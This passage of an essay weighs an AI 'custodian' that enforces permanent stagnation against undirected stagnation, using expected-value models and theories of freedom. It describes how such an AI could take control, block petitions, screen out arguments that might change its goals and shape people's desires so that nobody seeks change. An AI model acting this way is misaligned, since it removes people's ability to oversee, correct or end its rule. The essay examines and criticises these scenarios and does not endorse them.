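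Karnofsky chose the title because he considered lock-in one of the two weakest points in his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He thought technology could remove most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. Competition between societies seemed harder to remove, as Hanson had emphasized when criticizing him on his blog. Karnofsky replied that competition might still end if the first society to automate science gained a lead equivalent to several centuries, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if defense turned out to be much easier than attack. He said he was far from confident about any of this.

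This dispute is mainly about whether a custodian would ever gain control. A custodian that already ruled the earth would have no rival societies left, except possibly in space.

### Whether a custodian would decay

Another of Hanson's objections applies even after a custodian has won. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) argues that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it decays. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he says that legal systems and empires decay too, and asks whether a world government would. He observes that industries with many competing firms keep innovating, while single organizations tend to become rigid.

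Hanson's explanation of software decay suggests why a stagnant world might be an exception. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware and customers, its parts become more dependent on one another, until the program is very hard to change further. A custodian that had stopped progress would face no new hardware and few new demands. It could also go back to a stored original, which an aging empire can't do. The objection is much stronger against a world government that tries to manage a changing society.

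A custodian might still become bad at handling surprises after a million years without any. But this weakness wouldn't loosen its control until something new happened, and the custodian maintains the stagnation by preventing new things.

Hanson also doubts that one power would take over the world. He thinks only one scenario comes close to producing permanent values, a single AI suddenly leaping far ahead of everyone else, and he is skeptical of such leaps. He worries more about world governments that people choose to create. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he had overlooked the most worrying scenario, a competent world government with bad values. He and MacAskill therefore disagree more about how the world might come under permanent control than about whether it could.

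### Reflection, rivals and aliens

Thinking harder about what is right might lead a custodian to release people. If careful reflection leads very different minds to similar values, as some philosophers hope, a custodian that began with harsh goals might end with generous ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that this could happen to institutions that pursue philosophy seriously. But a custodian that halted progress to protect its goals would also have reason to avoid philosophy, which could change them. Even if it did reflect, the values it reached might not favor release.

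Competition between several AIs is a better reason to doubt that a stagnation would last. An AI that gave up research would risk falling behind one that didn't. They could stop safely only if they all stopped together and could check that the others had stopped. MacAskill thinks such checks may become possible if people learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Two countries could then give all their military AIs the same treaty to enforce. If the AIs competed instead, technology would probably keep advancing, but humans might have no part in it. Human stagnation would then end only if some of the gains reached people.

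Aliens could defeat a custodian that had eliminated every rival on Earth. Hanson expects competition with them in roughly a billion years, and *AGI and Lock-in* puts the first sighting of another civilization billions of years away. Even if every encounter freed the humans, which is not guaranteed, one encounter in a billion years would mean a recovery rate of about one in ten million per century.

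### Exits that only the custodian can open

Enforced stagnation could therefore end if the custodian's goals drifted, it reconsidered, a rival defeated it, or aliens arrived. If the combined chance of these events were 1 percent per century, half of all such stagnations would end within about 6,900 years. Enforced stagnation could even end sooner than undirected stagnation, but the people living in it could do almost nothing to bring about any of these events.

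People can lose their influence without a custodian. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models chatbots and users who entrench each other's beliefs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes AI-run governments whose fixed values outlast the moral views they were based on. But in those cases nobody is working to defeat each attempt at change.

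People would have the most influence before the custodian took power. Its designers could set a date on which it must step down. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists such explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. The designers could also make the custodian obey a popular vote. Unlike a stopping date, a binding vote would let later generations decide when to end the stagnation, so the AI would not be enforcing it against their will.

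If the designers included neither, people could only try to persuade the custodian. It might listen, as human rulers sometimes do. But MacAskill notes that even a human dictator with total power would never have to hear an opposing view, and a custodian trying to prevent drift would have a further reason not to listen. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could use simpler AI systems to recognize arguments that had unsettled its judgment and stop them from reaching its main systems again. If a petition nearly persuaded the custodian, similar petitions might therefore be blocked.

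## What the chance of recovery is worth when living standards are equal

A custodian that blocks the ways out of stagnation lowers the recovery rate without necessarily making anyone alive at the time worse off. The loss falls on later generations, who miss the better lives that recovery would have brought. Simple arithmetic shows how large that loss could be and when a custodian might still be worth having. The values and probabilities in these examples are illustrations, not estimates.

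### Adding up a hundred centuries

Let a century of life in stagnation be worth 1 and a century of life after recovery be worth 10. These figures stand for how well people's lives go, so 10 doesn't mean ten times the income. Suppose civilization lasts 100 centuries. It starts in stagnation, has a chance *r* of recovering at the end of each century, and keeps progressing once it has recovered.

A hundred centuries of recovered life would be worth 1,000, and each century in stagnation takes 9 off that. The expected total is therefore

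*V* = 1,000 − 9*S*, where *S* = [1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰] / *r*.

Here *S* is the average number of centuries in stagnation.

Suppose the undirected world has a recovery rate of 0.2 per century, roughly what four independent escape routes with a 5 percent chance each would give. It spends five centuries in stagnation on average, and its expected total is 955. If the custodian's world has a rate of 0.0001, it spends 99.5 centuries in stagnation on average, and its expected total is about 104. Both worlds are worth 1 in the first century, so the whole difference comes from later centuries. To match the undirected world, the custodian would have to raise welfare under its rule from 1 to about 9.5, nearly the level after recovery.

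The gap between the two totals depends on the assumed chance of recovery and the value of life after it. A recovery rate of 0.2 per century is generous, given how slowly birth rates might rebound and how little family policy has achieved. At 0.02, the undirected world's total falls to about 610. If the custodian had a 1 percent chance per century of relenting, its world's total would rise to about 430. The value of recovered life matters even more. If it were 2 instead of 10, the original rates would give totals of 195 for the undirected world and 100 for the custodian's, and the custodian could match the undirected world by doubling the welfare level.

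The model also gives every century the same weight, however many people live in it. Baum and colleagues note that the total quality of life across a population matters in some ethical theories, and the average in others. Adding up everyone's welfare would increase the ratio between the two totals, because a stagnant population that keeps shrinking soon contributes almost nothing, while a recovery could restore the population.

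### How much the distant future counts

The custodian's disadvantage shrinks if the future is short or if later centuries count for less.

| Assumption | Undirected world (rate 0.2) | Custodian's world (rate 0.0001) | Welfare level a custodian would need to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 centuries, no discounting | 955 | 104 | 9.5 |
| 10 centuries, no discounting | 60 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1 century, no discounting | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
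| 100 centuries, discounted by 0.1% a year | 73 | 11 | 6.9 |
| 100 centuries, discounted by 1.1% a year | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The two worlds tie exactly over a single century because the model allows recovery only at the end of a century. If recovery came halfway through on average, the undirected world would be worth 1.9 and the custodian's world 1, but that gap would still be tiny compared with the one over a hundred centuries.

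Jones's planner discounts the future at about 1.1 percent a year. Anyone who uses that rate should accept a custodian that roughly doubles the welfare level, even though the stagnation would almost certainly last ten thousand years.

MacAskill thinks distance in time alone is no reason to discount an outcome. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization he co-founded, he asks listeners to imagine dropping glass on a hiking trail and knowing that someone will cut themselves on it in a hundred years. The delay seems no excuse for leaving the glass there. He adds that preventing a genocide matters just as much whether it would happen in a thousand years or a hundred thousand. The examples are persuasive about harm to people who will exist. But Baum and colleagues point out that on some theories, only effects on people who already exist matter. On those theories the two worlds are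 nearly equal, since most people now alive will die within the first century.

A planner may also give the distant future less weight because nobody may be alive to enjoy it, and MacAskill's examples are not an objection to this kind of discount. It is based on a prediction about survival, and the best argument for a custodian is based on the same prediction.

### Finding out that an arrangement is wrong

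So far the model has assumed that people know what a good future looks like. They may be wrong, in which case a way out of stagnation is also valuable because it lets them act on what they learn later.

Economists worked out this point in the 1970s while studying land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when development is permanent and the benefits of preservation are uncertain. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases people can build later if they preserve the land now, but they can't bring back the wilderness or the forest after building.

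Suppose a society can adopt an arrangement that is worth 10 per period if its values are right and 0 if they are wrong. The chance that they are right is 0.7. A safe alternative is worth 6 per period either way. (What it means for values to be right is disputed. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* suggests thinking of the moral view you would endorse with perfect information and unlimited time to reflect.)

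If the arrangement is irreversible, its expected value over two periods is 2 × 0.7 × 10 = 14. Now suppose that after one period people find out whether their values were right, and can drop the arrangement if they weren't. The expected value is then 7 in the first period and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 in the second, for a total of 15.8. The ability to drop the arrangement is worth 1.8. Over a hundred periods, with the same discovery after the first, the total would be 700 if the arrangement is irreversible and about 878 if people can drop it.

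Delaying a good arrangement can be better than committing to it immediately. Someone who ignored the chance of learning would commit immediately, because the arrangement is worth 7 per period on average and the safe alternative only 6. That gives an average of 14 over two periods. But a society that starts with the safe alternative, learns, and then makes an irreversible choice gets 6 in the first period and an average of 8.8 in the second, for a total of 14.8. Henry proved that decision-makers who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose irreversible options too often, even if they don't mind risk.

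Arrow and Fisher called the value of learning in such cases quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, waiting without learning anything would give 6 + 7 = 13 rather than 14.8, so the information is worth 1.8. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this from a measure common in finance, the net value of preserving the option once learning is taken into account. Here that is 14.8 − 14 = 0.8, and this smaller figure determines whether waiting is worth it for a society.

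Keeping options open is not always an advantage. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it is an advantage in more cases than economists generally recognize, but not when people are very unwilling to accept a worse period in exchange for a better one at another time. The example also assumes that people learn the truth. If they instead judge wrongly more than about 39 percent of the time, and are as likely to drop a good arrangement as to keep a bad one, the freedom to change the arrangement makes the expected outcome worse.

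### Mill and Popper on correcting errors

Two philosophers had made a similar case for keeping a society open to correction long before the economists quantified it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they are infallible. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that because any ruler may turn out to be bad or incompetent, political philosophy should ask how institutions can limit the damage rather than who should rule. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed.

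Mill's argument is mostly about discovering an error, and Popper's is about being able to act on the discovery. A society needs both, so if people have a chance *L* of discovering that their arrangement is wrong and a chance *K* of then being able to drop it, the gain in the example is 1.8 × *L* × *K*. A custodian that allowed free speech but ignored people's conclusions would leave *L* high but set *K* to zero, making the gain zero. People in the undirected world may be too few to find many new technologies, but they can still change their minds about how to live and reorganize their societies to match.

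MacAskill applies this reasoning to the long-term future. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants humanity to keep its options open and try many cultures and political systems, an approach he likens to Mill's defense of liberty. A writer in Prospect agrees that it is better to build a society capable of moral progress than to commit entirely to one set of political, sexual or religious views.

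But Popper's argument works only if somebody survives a mistake and can correct it, as with a bad tax policy. A wrong decision about engineered viruses might kill everyone.

### The custodian's best defense

A society that is free to leave stagnation may do so by dying out. The custodian could argue that it has blocked the ways out of stagnation because some of them lead to decline.

MacAskill himself makes much of the case. Reason reports that he thinks stagnation may be "one of the biggest sources of risk of extinction or permanent civilizational collapse". He compares civilization to a climber on a sheer cliff, who will tire and fall if he stops but will be safe if he reaches the top. A society that stops advancing today keeps nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens, but never develops better protection against them. MacAskill considers it entirely plausible that stagnation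 would last hundreds or thousands of years, and a small risk adds up over that time. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* describe this risk as "purely additive", because after growth resumes, people still have to survive the new technologies they would have faced anyway.

Leopold Aschenbrenner reaches a similar conclusion in *The Risks of Stagnation*, published in Works in Progress. He concedes that faster growth could raise the danger at first, but he expects it to get humanity through the dangerous period sooner. Under stagnation, the risk would stay high until a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe eventually happened.

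MacAskill and Aschenbrenner use this to argue for growth, but it applies mainly to stagnation that nobody supervises. A superintelligent AI could guard the weapons, monitor the laboratories and deflect asteroids, and so protect a stagnant civilization from catastrophe indefinitely.

To see when that would be worth it, keep the undirected world's total chance of leaving stagnation at 0.2 per century, but let some of the exits lead to extinction, which is worth 0 from then on. Assume that the custodian prevents extinction completely. If a share *p* of the exits lead to recovery, the undirected world's expected total is

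5 + 950*p*.

This equals the custodian's 104 when *p* is about 10.5 percent, so custody is worth more once extinction is more than about 8.6 times as likely as recovery. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the chance of surviving from how good the future is if we survive, which explains the result. Under the custodian, survival is certain but the future has about a tenth of its possible value, so custody is worth about as much as a one-in-ten chance of the full value.

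With a total exit rate of 0.2, the chance of extinction would have to be about 18 percent per century to reach that threshold. This is higher than Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks over the next hundred years. If the chance of recovery alone were 20 percent per century, custody could never be the better option in this model. Even if the chance of extinction were the remaining 80 percent, the undirected world's total would be about 199.

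The custodian's case gets much stronger if recovery is unlikely. An extinction risk of about 8.5 percent is enough to favor custody if the chance of recovery is 1 percent per century, and a risk of 0.8 percent is enough if that chance is 0.1 percent. For comparison, the notes to *What We Owe the Future* cite 2021 forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that imply a 0.6 percent chance, by 2100, of an engineered pandemic that kills at least 95 percent of people. Such a pandemic would probably leave survivors, but it is only one of several dangers. The dispute over custody therefore depends at least as much on the chance of recovery as on the chance of disaster.

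The value of recovery also depends on what happens afterward. The model assumes that a recovered society is safe, but the "purely additive" point is a reason to doubt this. If half of all recovered societies destroyed themselves with new technology soon afterward, custody would be better once extinction during the stagnation was about 3.8 times as likely as recovery. If every recovered society faced a 5 percent risk of extinction each century forever, custody would be better once the two were about equally likely. The case against the custodian therefore depends on Aschenbrenner's claim that growth leads to safety, because recovery is worth much less if growth leads only to more danger.

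### How dangerous an unsupervised stagnation is

The custodian's defense is easy to overstate, because most disasters fall short of extinction. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* cite a calculation by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller that if the yearly chance of a war involving the whole international system is 2 percent, a seventy-year period has only about a 25 percent chance of passing without one. At that rate, a stagnation of five centuries would almost certainly include such a war. But MacAskill believes that even if a nuclear war killed 99 percent of people, survivors could rebuild fairly quickly, since they would still have much of the knowledge from the last few centuries.

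However, rebuilding could become harder after a long stagnation. *What We Owe the Future* puts the energy left in surface coal at about 7,800 exajoules, slightly more than the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. People recovering from a collapse could use that coal to industrialize again, but a stagnant society that never found good replacements for fossil fuels might burn it before a collapse.

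Uncertainty about the level of risk also matters. In an example from the same notes, someone is 90 percent confident in a theory that gives collapse a 1 percent chance per century and 10 percent confident in one that gives it a 40 percent chance. Their overall estimate is 4.9 percent per century. If a collapse happens, the pessimistic theory becomes far more likely, and the estimated chance of another collapse after recovery rises to about 33 percent per century.

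In the same example, every century without a collapse is evidence for the optimistic theory. A stagnant society has about an 81 percent chance of surviving ten centuries, compared with 61 percent if the risk were a constant 4.9 percent per century. This higher chance of survival weakens the custodian's case, though a custodian could answer that it is insuring people in case the pessimistic theory is true.

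The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues that MacAskill overrates the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold. Most of the difference comes from the chance that stagnation begins this century, which MacAskill puts at 35 percent and Lifland at 5 percent. This disagreement doesn't affect a comparison between two worlds that are already stagnant. Lifland also expects a stagnation to last about two-thirds as long as MacAskill expects, which does affect the comparison because a shorter stagnation means less exposure to danger and less need for a custodian.

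### Protection without stagnation

Even if an unsupervised stagnation is very dangerous, the custodian has to explain why keeping people safe requires stopping progress. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill describes two defenses against pandemics that would let most research continue. Governments could screen wastewater everywhere for unknown viruses, and they could install lights that emit far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet that may sterilize the air and surfaces in a room. Far-UVC was at an early stage when he said this, and a society that had stopped inventing might never finish developing it.

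A superintelligent AI should be able to do at least as well. If it removed the risk of extinction and left the recovery rate at 0.2, the expected total would be 955. If it also blocked half of all routes to recovery because it judged them too dangerous, the rate would fall to 0.1, but the total would still be 910. Under full custody, the total would be 104. On these numbers, nearly all of the loss comes from blocking the last few routes, so the need for protection supports a guardian that forbids some things, but not one that forbids progress.

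Ord has suggested something similar, according to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks humanity should perhaps lock in a commitment to avoid extinction and other terrible outcomes, but for now should try not to lock in anything else.

The custodian could reply that nobody can tell in advance which research is safe, and that over ten thousand years even small chances of a new weapon add up. That is a serious problem for a guardian that must approve or reject each project. But it is a weaker reason to stop all research, because the custodian could let research proceed slowly, control the results, and build defenses before anyone used those results.

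If even that were too risky at first, custody could be temporary. Five centuries of full custody followed by release into a world with a recovery rate of 0.2 would also give a total of 910. The delay lowers the total by only 45, so people who expected a few especially dangerous centuries could reasonably accept it. But it would be difficult to ensure that the custodian ends its custody. If it decides each time whether the world is safe enough, the caution that justified the first five centuries could also justify the next five, and after twenty extensions none of the hundred centuries would remain.

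### Does the power to change course add anything?

On most of these assumptions, the protective argument does not justify permanent, complete stagnation. If recovery has a reasonable chance and leads to a fairly safe future, enforced stagnation is much worse than undirected stagnation, even when people live equally well in both. But a skeptic can accept this and still deny that revisability explains why enforced stagnation is worse.

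In the model, the power to change course matters only because it leads to better lives later. The gap between 955 and 104 is all welfare in later centuries. The two worlds have the same present welfare but different expected welfare, so on this view, anyone who says that enforced stagnation is worse despite equal living standards has compared living standards at only one time.

In the model, recoverability raises a world's expected total, but revisability adds nothing by itself. If a custodian had a 20 percent chance per century of releasing people, regardless of what they did, its world would also have an expected total of 955. A society that was free to restart progress but had only a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wanting to would have an expected total of 104, the same as a society under the strict custodian.

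Appealing to option value doesn't answer the objection. In the two-period example, any society whose arrangement ends when it proves wrong gets the 15.8, whether the people or a custodian ends it. If the custodian recognized mistakes better than people do, the calculation would favor leaving the decision to it. Mill and Popper had good reasons to distrust rulers who claimed such wisdom, but those reasons concern how likely rulers are to be wrong and how rarely they admit it.

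A defender of revisability can fairly reply that nobody knows a custodian's true release rate. People who can end an arrangement themselves don't have to guess the custodian's intentions, so revisability is a good safeguard for future welfare. That makes it important in practice, but only as a means of protecting welfare. Someone who still prefers the undirected world when everyone knows that both totals are 955 must value something the totals don't include, such as freedom for its own sake.

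## Whether losing the power to change course is bad in itself

In John Locke's *Of Power*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, somebody carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke concludes that he stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because liberty is the power to do something or not do it, whichever one prefers, and the man couldn't leave if he preferred to. If he doesn't know about the lock and would never have tried the door, it is unclear whether he has lost anything.

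A contented population under a custodian could be in the same position. Imagine two billion people who like their lives and would never try to restart progress. The custodian would stop them if they tried, but it never has to. If it vanished, every life would go exactly as before, and the chance of recovery would still be zero. So if the lock is bad, the reason can't be that it changes how people's lives turn out.

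They could be staying voluntarily even if they knew about the custodian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* suggests that a person's choice to stay can still cause them to stay even when a lock would have kept them there anyway.

### An option nobody would use

A welfarist thinks only the quality of people's lives makes an outcome better or worse, so an unused option matters only if it affects someone's life. Many unused options do. For example, a fire exit lets an audience relax, and an employee who could easily resign may get better treatment from her boss. But Locke's man doesn't know about the lock, and nobody treats him differently because of it, so a welfarist concludes that he has lost nothing.

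Welfarists can also explain why many people feel otherwise. Real people get hungry or hear bad news from home, and then a locked door can harm them. It is hard to imagine a man who will never want to leave a room, and harder to imagine a whole population that stays content for thousands of years. A good part of the discomfort is probably a response to a risk that the example tells us to ignore.

Some welfarists give more weight to options that people never use. On hybrid accounts of wellbeing, a life goes well when it contains valuable things that the person also endorses. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* examines Serena Olsaretti's argument that the best way to promote endorsement is to give people the freedom to forgo wellbeing as well as to attain valuable things. If she is right, being able to leave stagnation could improve the lives of people who never do. But it would do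 so through their attitudes, which wouldn't change if an AI removed the option without their knowledge.

### Freedom beyond the things it lets us do

In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), the political philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom also has non-specific value, which is additional to the value of any particular freedom. People argue about how free a society is and whether it should have more freedom. He reasons that if freedom mattered only because of the particular things it let people do, there would be no reason to ask about the total. Capturing this non-specific value requires measuring freedom without regard to how good the options are, so Carter uses the physical extent of the actions open to a person.

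When he was ten, his father took him to the border between East and West Germany and explained that the soldier in the tower would shoot anyone who kept walking across the grass. According to Carter, such a guard makes even a villager who has never wanted to cross less free.

Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka think that only particular freedoms matter. Reason's *Taking Rights Seriously*, a review of Dworkin's book of that name, quotes his claim that there is no general right to liberty. For example, he says he has no political right to drive up Lexington Avenue, a one-way street. The one-way sign removes an option, but that option, unlike freedom of speech, protects nothing important. On this view, once we know what each particular freedom is worth, we learn nothing more by asking how much freedom there is overall. Carter agrees that the total is redundant if it only adds up the worth of the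 options, but he replies that Dworkin and Kymlicka considered only measures of that kind.

The disagreement matters less in judging a custodian than in judging a traffic sign, because the freedom to change a whole society's direction is plainly important. Kymlicka argues that people have an essential interest in being able to revise mistaken beliefs about what is good, and a custodian that stopped them from changing their way of life would frustrate that interest. But this reason is weaker if people would never revise anything. For a perfectly contented population, the only remaining reason to value the freedom may be the non-specific value that Carter defends.

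That value is an awkward basis for a complaint against a custodian, because Carter's measure gives the exit no special weight among people's options. A custodian that blocked research but cured diseases and provided cheap travel might leave people with more freedom overall than they would have without it. Matthew Kramer, another theorist of freedom, adjusts the physical measure for the importance of the options, so the exit could count heavily. Carter objects, rightly it seems, that this brings back the value of particular freedoms. If losing the exit is especially bad, the reason must be what people could do with it or who closed it.

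### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's theory is about who controls whether a person's options stay open. He traces it to the Romans and told Persuasion that, for them, being free meant not having a boss. So a slave was unfree even if his master was gentle and let him do as he liked. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) sets out the idea in steps, which apply to a custodian as follows.

1. An agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things.
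2. An agent dominates a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does.
3. People are unfree if another agent has this power over their basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in their society.
4. A custodian has this power.
5. People under a custodian are therefore unfree, however well it treats them.

Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire workers for their political views but lets them speak freely at election time. The workers speak by the employer's permission, even if they don't know it. Someone who learns years later that another person had such power over them learns that they were less free than they thought. Locke's contented man would be unfree for the same reason if somebody outside controlled the lock.

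Restarting progress isn't obviously a basic liberty, since no single person can do it. But Pettit's examples of basic liberties include communicating, associating with others and using material resources. A custodian able to stop any research project could interfere with all three.

A custodian also seems to be the kind of agent that can dominate people. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents devise new plans as situations arise, while others have a ready plan for each of a few situations, like a team of lifeguards prepared for rip currents and cramp. Even the lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim. So a custodian could dominate people without having feelings, or even much inventiveness. It would have to know that it has the power, but a superintelligence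 presumably would know this.

One could object that a custodian with fixed goals can't choose to stop blocking progress, which makes it more like a wall than a master. Sparrow (2023) discusses a similar problem in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, which argues that people living under a benevolent superintelligence would be like the pets of kind owners. He thinks they might keep their freedom if the AI were designed so that it couldn't want to act against their interests, but he is unsure that such a machine would still be an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most of us can't want to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.

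Luck's reply is convincing, and it also applies to a custodian, which, unlike a wall, has to notice a new line of research and work out how to stop it. Pettit calls a power arbitrary when the people subject to it can't control it, so a custodian that never changes its mind can be just as arbitrary as an unpredictable one.

Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit's theory makes everyone unfree, because enough other people could always join together and overpower you. Pettit answers that a group that might form is not yet an agent with power over anyone. Whether or not this answer works, a custodian is already a single agent with that power.

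The custodian would be less objectionable under Kolodny's own theory. He objects mainly to one person ranking below another in a social hierarchy. He thinks only individual human beings can stand in that relation, and the inferiority has to show in what they do or feel. Neither condition is met when people live contentedly under a machine they have never noticed.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this must be bad. If domination is always unacceptable, then even religious believers should apparently wish that God didn't exist. Luck also imagines a decadent humanity that sets out to destroy or subdue all other intelligent life, until an AI intervenes. The world with that AI is better, although its people are less free.

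This shows that the benefits of domination can outweigh its downsides, but not that it has none. Luck's ideal AI would leave people as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to step in when that was right. A custodian that stopped all progress would take away far more freedom.

### Permission that nobody can enforce

Suppose a custodian would let people restart progress as soon as they asked, but nobody could force it to. A welfarist would find nothing missing, provided that the custodian really would agree. For defenders of negative freedom, the absence of obstacles that other agents impose, the answer depends on whether a constraint limits freedom only if it has some real probability or whether its mere possibility is enough, a question Carter raises. If probability matters, people who need only ask have lost very little. Pettit would call them unfree because they need permission.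 List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, take a position between the liberal and republican ones, but they too require constraints to be robustly absent, so they would presumably agree with Pettit.

Pettit's standard may be impossible for any superintelligence to meet. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes the republican remedy as "antipower", meaning that people also have power over whoever governs them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that republicans normally fight domination by reforming institutions, for example by narrowing an agency's mandate or replacing its officials. Those reforms would not help if the domination comes from a permanent gap in ability. A legal right to overrule the AI is useless if people can't exercise it. Rost thinks the theory needs new work because it assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly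 comparable minds.

It seems too strong to call an AI that obeyed every popular vote a master just because it could perhaps stop obeying, though a strict reading of this view might imply that. If its design reliably made it carry out the votes, people would control its power and could readily change their arrangement. A custodian that merely happens to agree with its subjects offers them much less, because it could stop agreeing even if they did nothing to cause it.

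### Contentment made to order

A custodian could instead make sure that nobody asks. Locke gives a reason to think this would work. He argues that people act because they feel uneasy, not merely because they believe something else would be better. You can convince a poor man that plenty is better than poverty, but he will do nothing about it while he is content. On his view, if a custodian prevented this uneasiness, people could read all they liked about the benefits of progress and still not pursue it.

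Suppose the AI stops blocking research because it has shaped people so thoroughly that nobody wants to do any. By Locke's definition they are at liberty, since they could restart progress if they preferred to. He thinks it absurd to ask whether they are also free to prefer it. Their freedom is also intact by Carter's measure, which depends on which actions are open to people and not on what they want. Yet an AI that does this prevents recovery at least as effectively as one that shuts down laboratories.

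Pettit's theory handles the case better while the custodian is still there. He counts it as interference to manipulate how people understand their options, and a custodian that shapes minds could do that to anyone. But suppose it creates a generation that will pass on its contentment without help, and then switches itself off. The descendants still never leave, even though nobody dominates them.

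Welfarists would disagree about how well off the descendants are. The descendants are doing extremely well if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but if it also requires knowledge or achievement, then even if they don't mind, they may be missing a great deal.

The wrong here seems to be the shaping itself, which none of the three positions quite identifies. Parents and schools also influence what children want, but they compete with other influences, and children often reject what they are taught. The custodian removes exactly the desires that could end its arrangement. People's satisfaction is then very poor evidence that the arrangement is good, because they would be just as satisfied if it were bad. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's account has trouble with domination that people regard as consistent with their own best interests. Their opinion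 deserves little weight if the dominating agent produced it. Carter's father found an East German dictionary that defined freedom as the recognition of necessity, and a custodian could bring children up to accept that definition.

### Two islands

In the undirected world, people might be just as unable to escape stagnation as they are under a custodian. The island settlement described earlier has lost its last boatbuilder. On a second island, people can build boats, but a patrol ship sinks every boat that sets out. Life is comfortable on both islands, nobody from either will ever reach the mainland, and for now nobody wants to.

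A welfarist sees no difference between the two islands. Neither does Locke, who says that a man who can't move his legs as he chooses lacks freedom, whether paralysis or the stocks prevent him. People who understand freedom as the ability to act, as Carter says Amartya Sen and Philippe Van Parijs roughly do, should agree. Pettit does see a difference, because nobody dominates the first island. Defenders of negative freedom see one too, because no other agent created the first island's obstacle.

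On Pettit's theory, later generations in the undirected world are badly off in one respect but not unfree, even if earlier generations created the obstacle by having so few children. Pettit mentions that some theorists, Van Parijs among them, count interference that nobody commits knowingly, but he requires an agent that is aware of its power. Millions of couples deciding separately don't make up such an agent.

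Neither island has any revisability, since its people can't change their situation. The patrolled island still seems worse, though perhaps not by much while nobody wants to sail, and the lack of a way out can't explain the difference. A welfarist will suspect that we are thinking of a risk again, because a ship that sinks boats might one day shell the village. Pettit agrees that an attack is more worrying the more likely it is, but he thinks being in the ship's power is objectionable however unlikely an attack is.

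### Governing together

In either world, one person among two billion has almost no influence over whether the stagnation ends. A custodian takes away the power to change course, which people can only use together, so theories about what each person is free to do miss much of the loss.

Rost argues that communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even if a higher authority would get better results, because political participation has value of its own. Rost also cites David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

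One possible defense of a custodian comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thinks an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, even if they can't follow its reasoning. But Rost notes that people must still be able to compare the authority's record with what would have happened otherwise. If a custodian had stopped progress everywhere, they would have nothing to compare its record with.

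Even when recovery is equally hopeless in both worlds, people can govern themselves in one and not the other. If a parliament facing falling birth rates votes to restart progress and fails, it has still governed, as a government does when it tries and fails to end a recession. But if a superintelligent AI cancels the vote, the parliament has only advised the AI, which makes the decision.

This loss is probably small compared with the loss of future welfare. If losing the final say made each century of custody worth a tenth less, the custodian's total of 104 in the hundred-century example would fall by about 10, whereas the lower chance of recovery accounts for a loss of 851. For the two losses to be equal, the lack of self-government in a century would have to be more than eight times as bad as everything else in that century is good. Anyone who wants Luck's AI to prevent the atrocity already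 accepts that other values can outweigh freedom, though some people will refuse to weigh freedom against welfare at all.

### People who never agreed

Suppose the first generation chose custody in a fair vote. If people can vote at eighteen and live to ninety, nearly all the voters would be dead after 72 years, which is less than 1 percent of a ten-thousand-year stagnation. Everyone born after the vote would live under an arrangement they never accepted.

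That alone doesn't show that anyone has wronged them. Nobody agrees to the constitution or the language they are born into, and people in the undirected world never agreed to their ancestors' small families. Later generations may not be worse off than they would have been, either. Different institutions lead different couples to meet and to have children at different times, so most people born after centuries of custody would never have existed without it. If their lives are good, it is hard to say that custody harmed them, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem.

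Pettit's kind of complaint avoids this problem. A person born into slavery might never have existed without it, but still has a complaint against the master. The complaint is about the power the master has now and doesn't depend on how some other life would have gone. A custodian has the same kind of power over each new generation. In the undirected world, the ancestors whose choices caused the stagnation are dead and have no power over anyone.

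Later generations therefore have a grievance against a custodian that they wouldn't have against a constitution they could amend. Regular votes would remove that grievance only if people could end the custody by voting against it. Suppose the custodian asked people every thirty years whether they were happy with the arrangement, and large majorities always sincerely said yes. Their answers would show that they wanted to stay, as Locke's man did, but not that they had agreed to be locked in.

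## Testing revisability against other explanations

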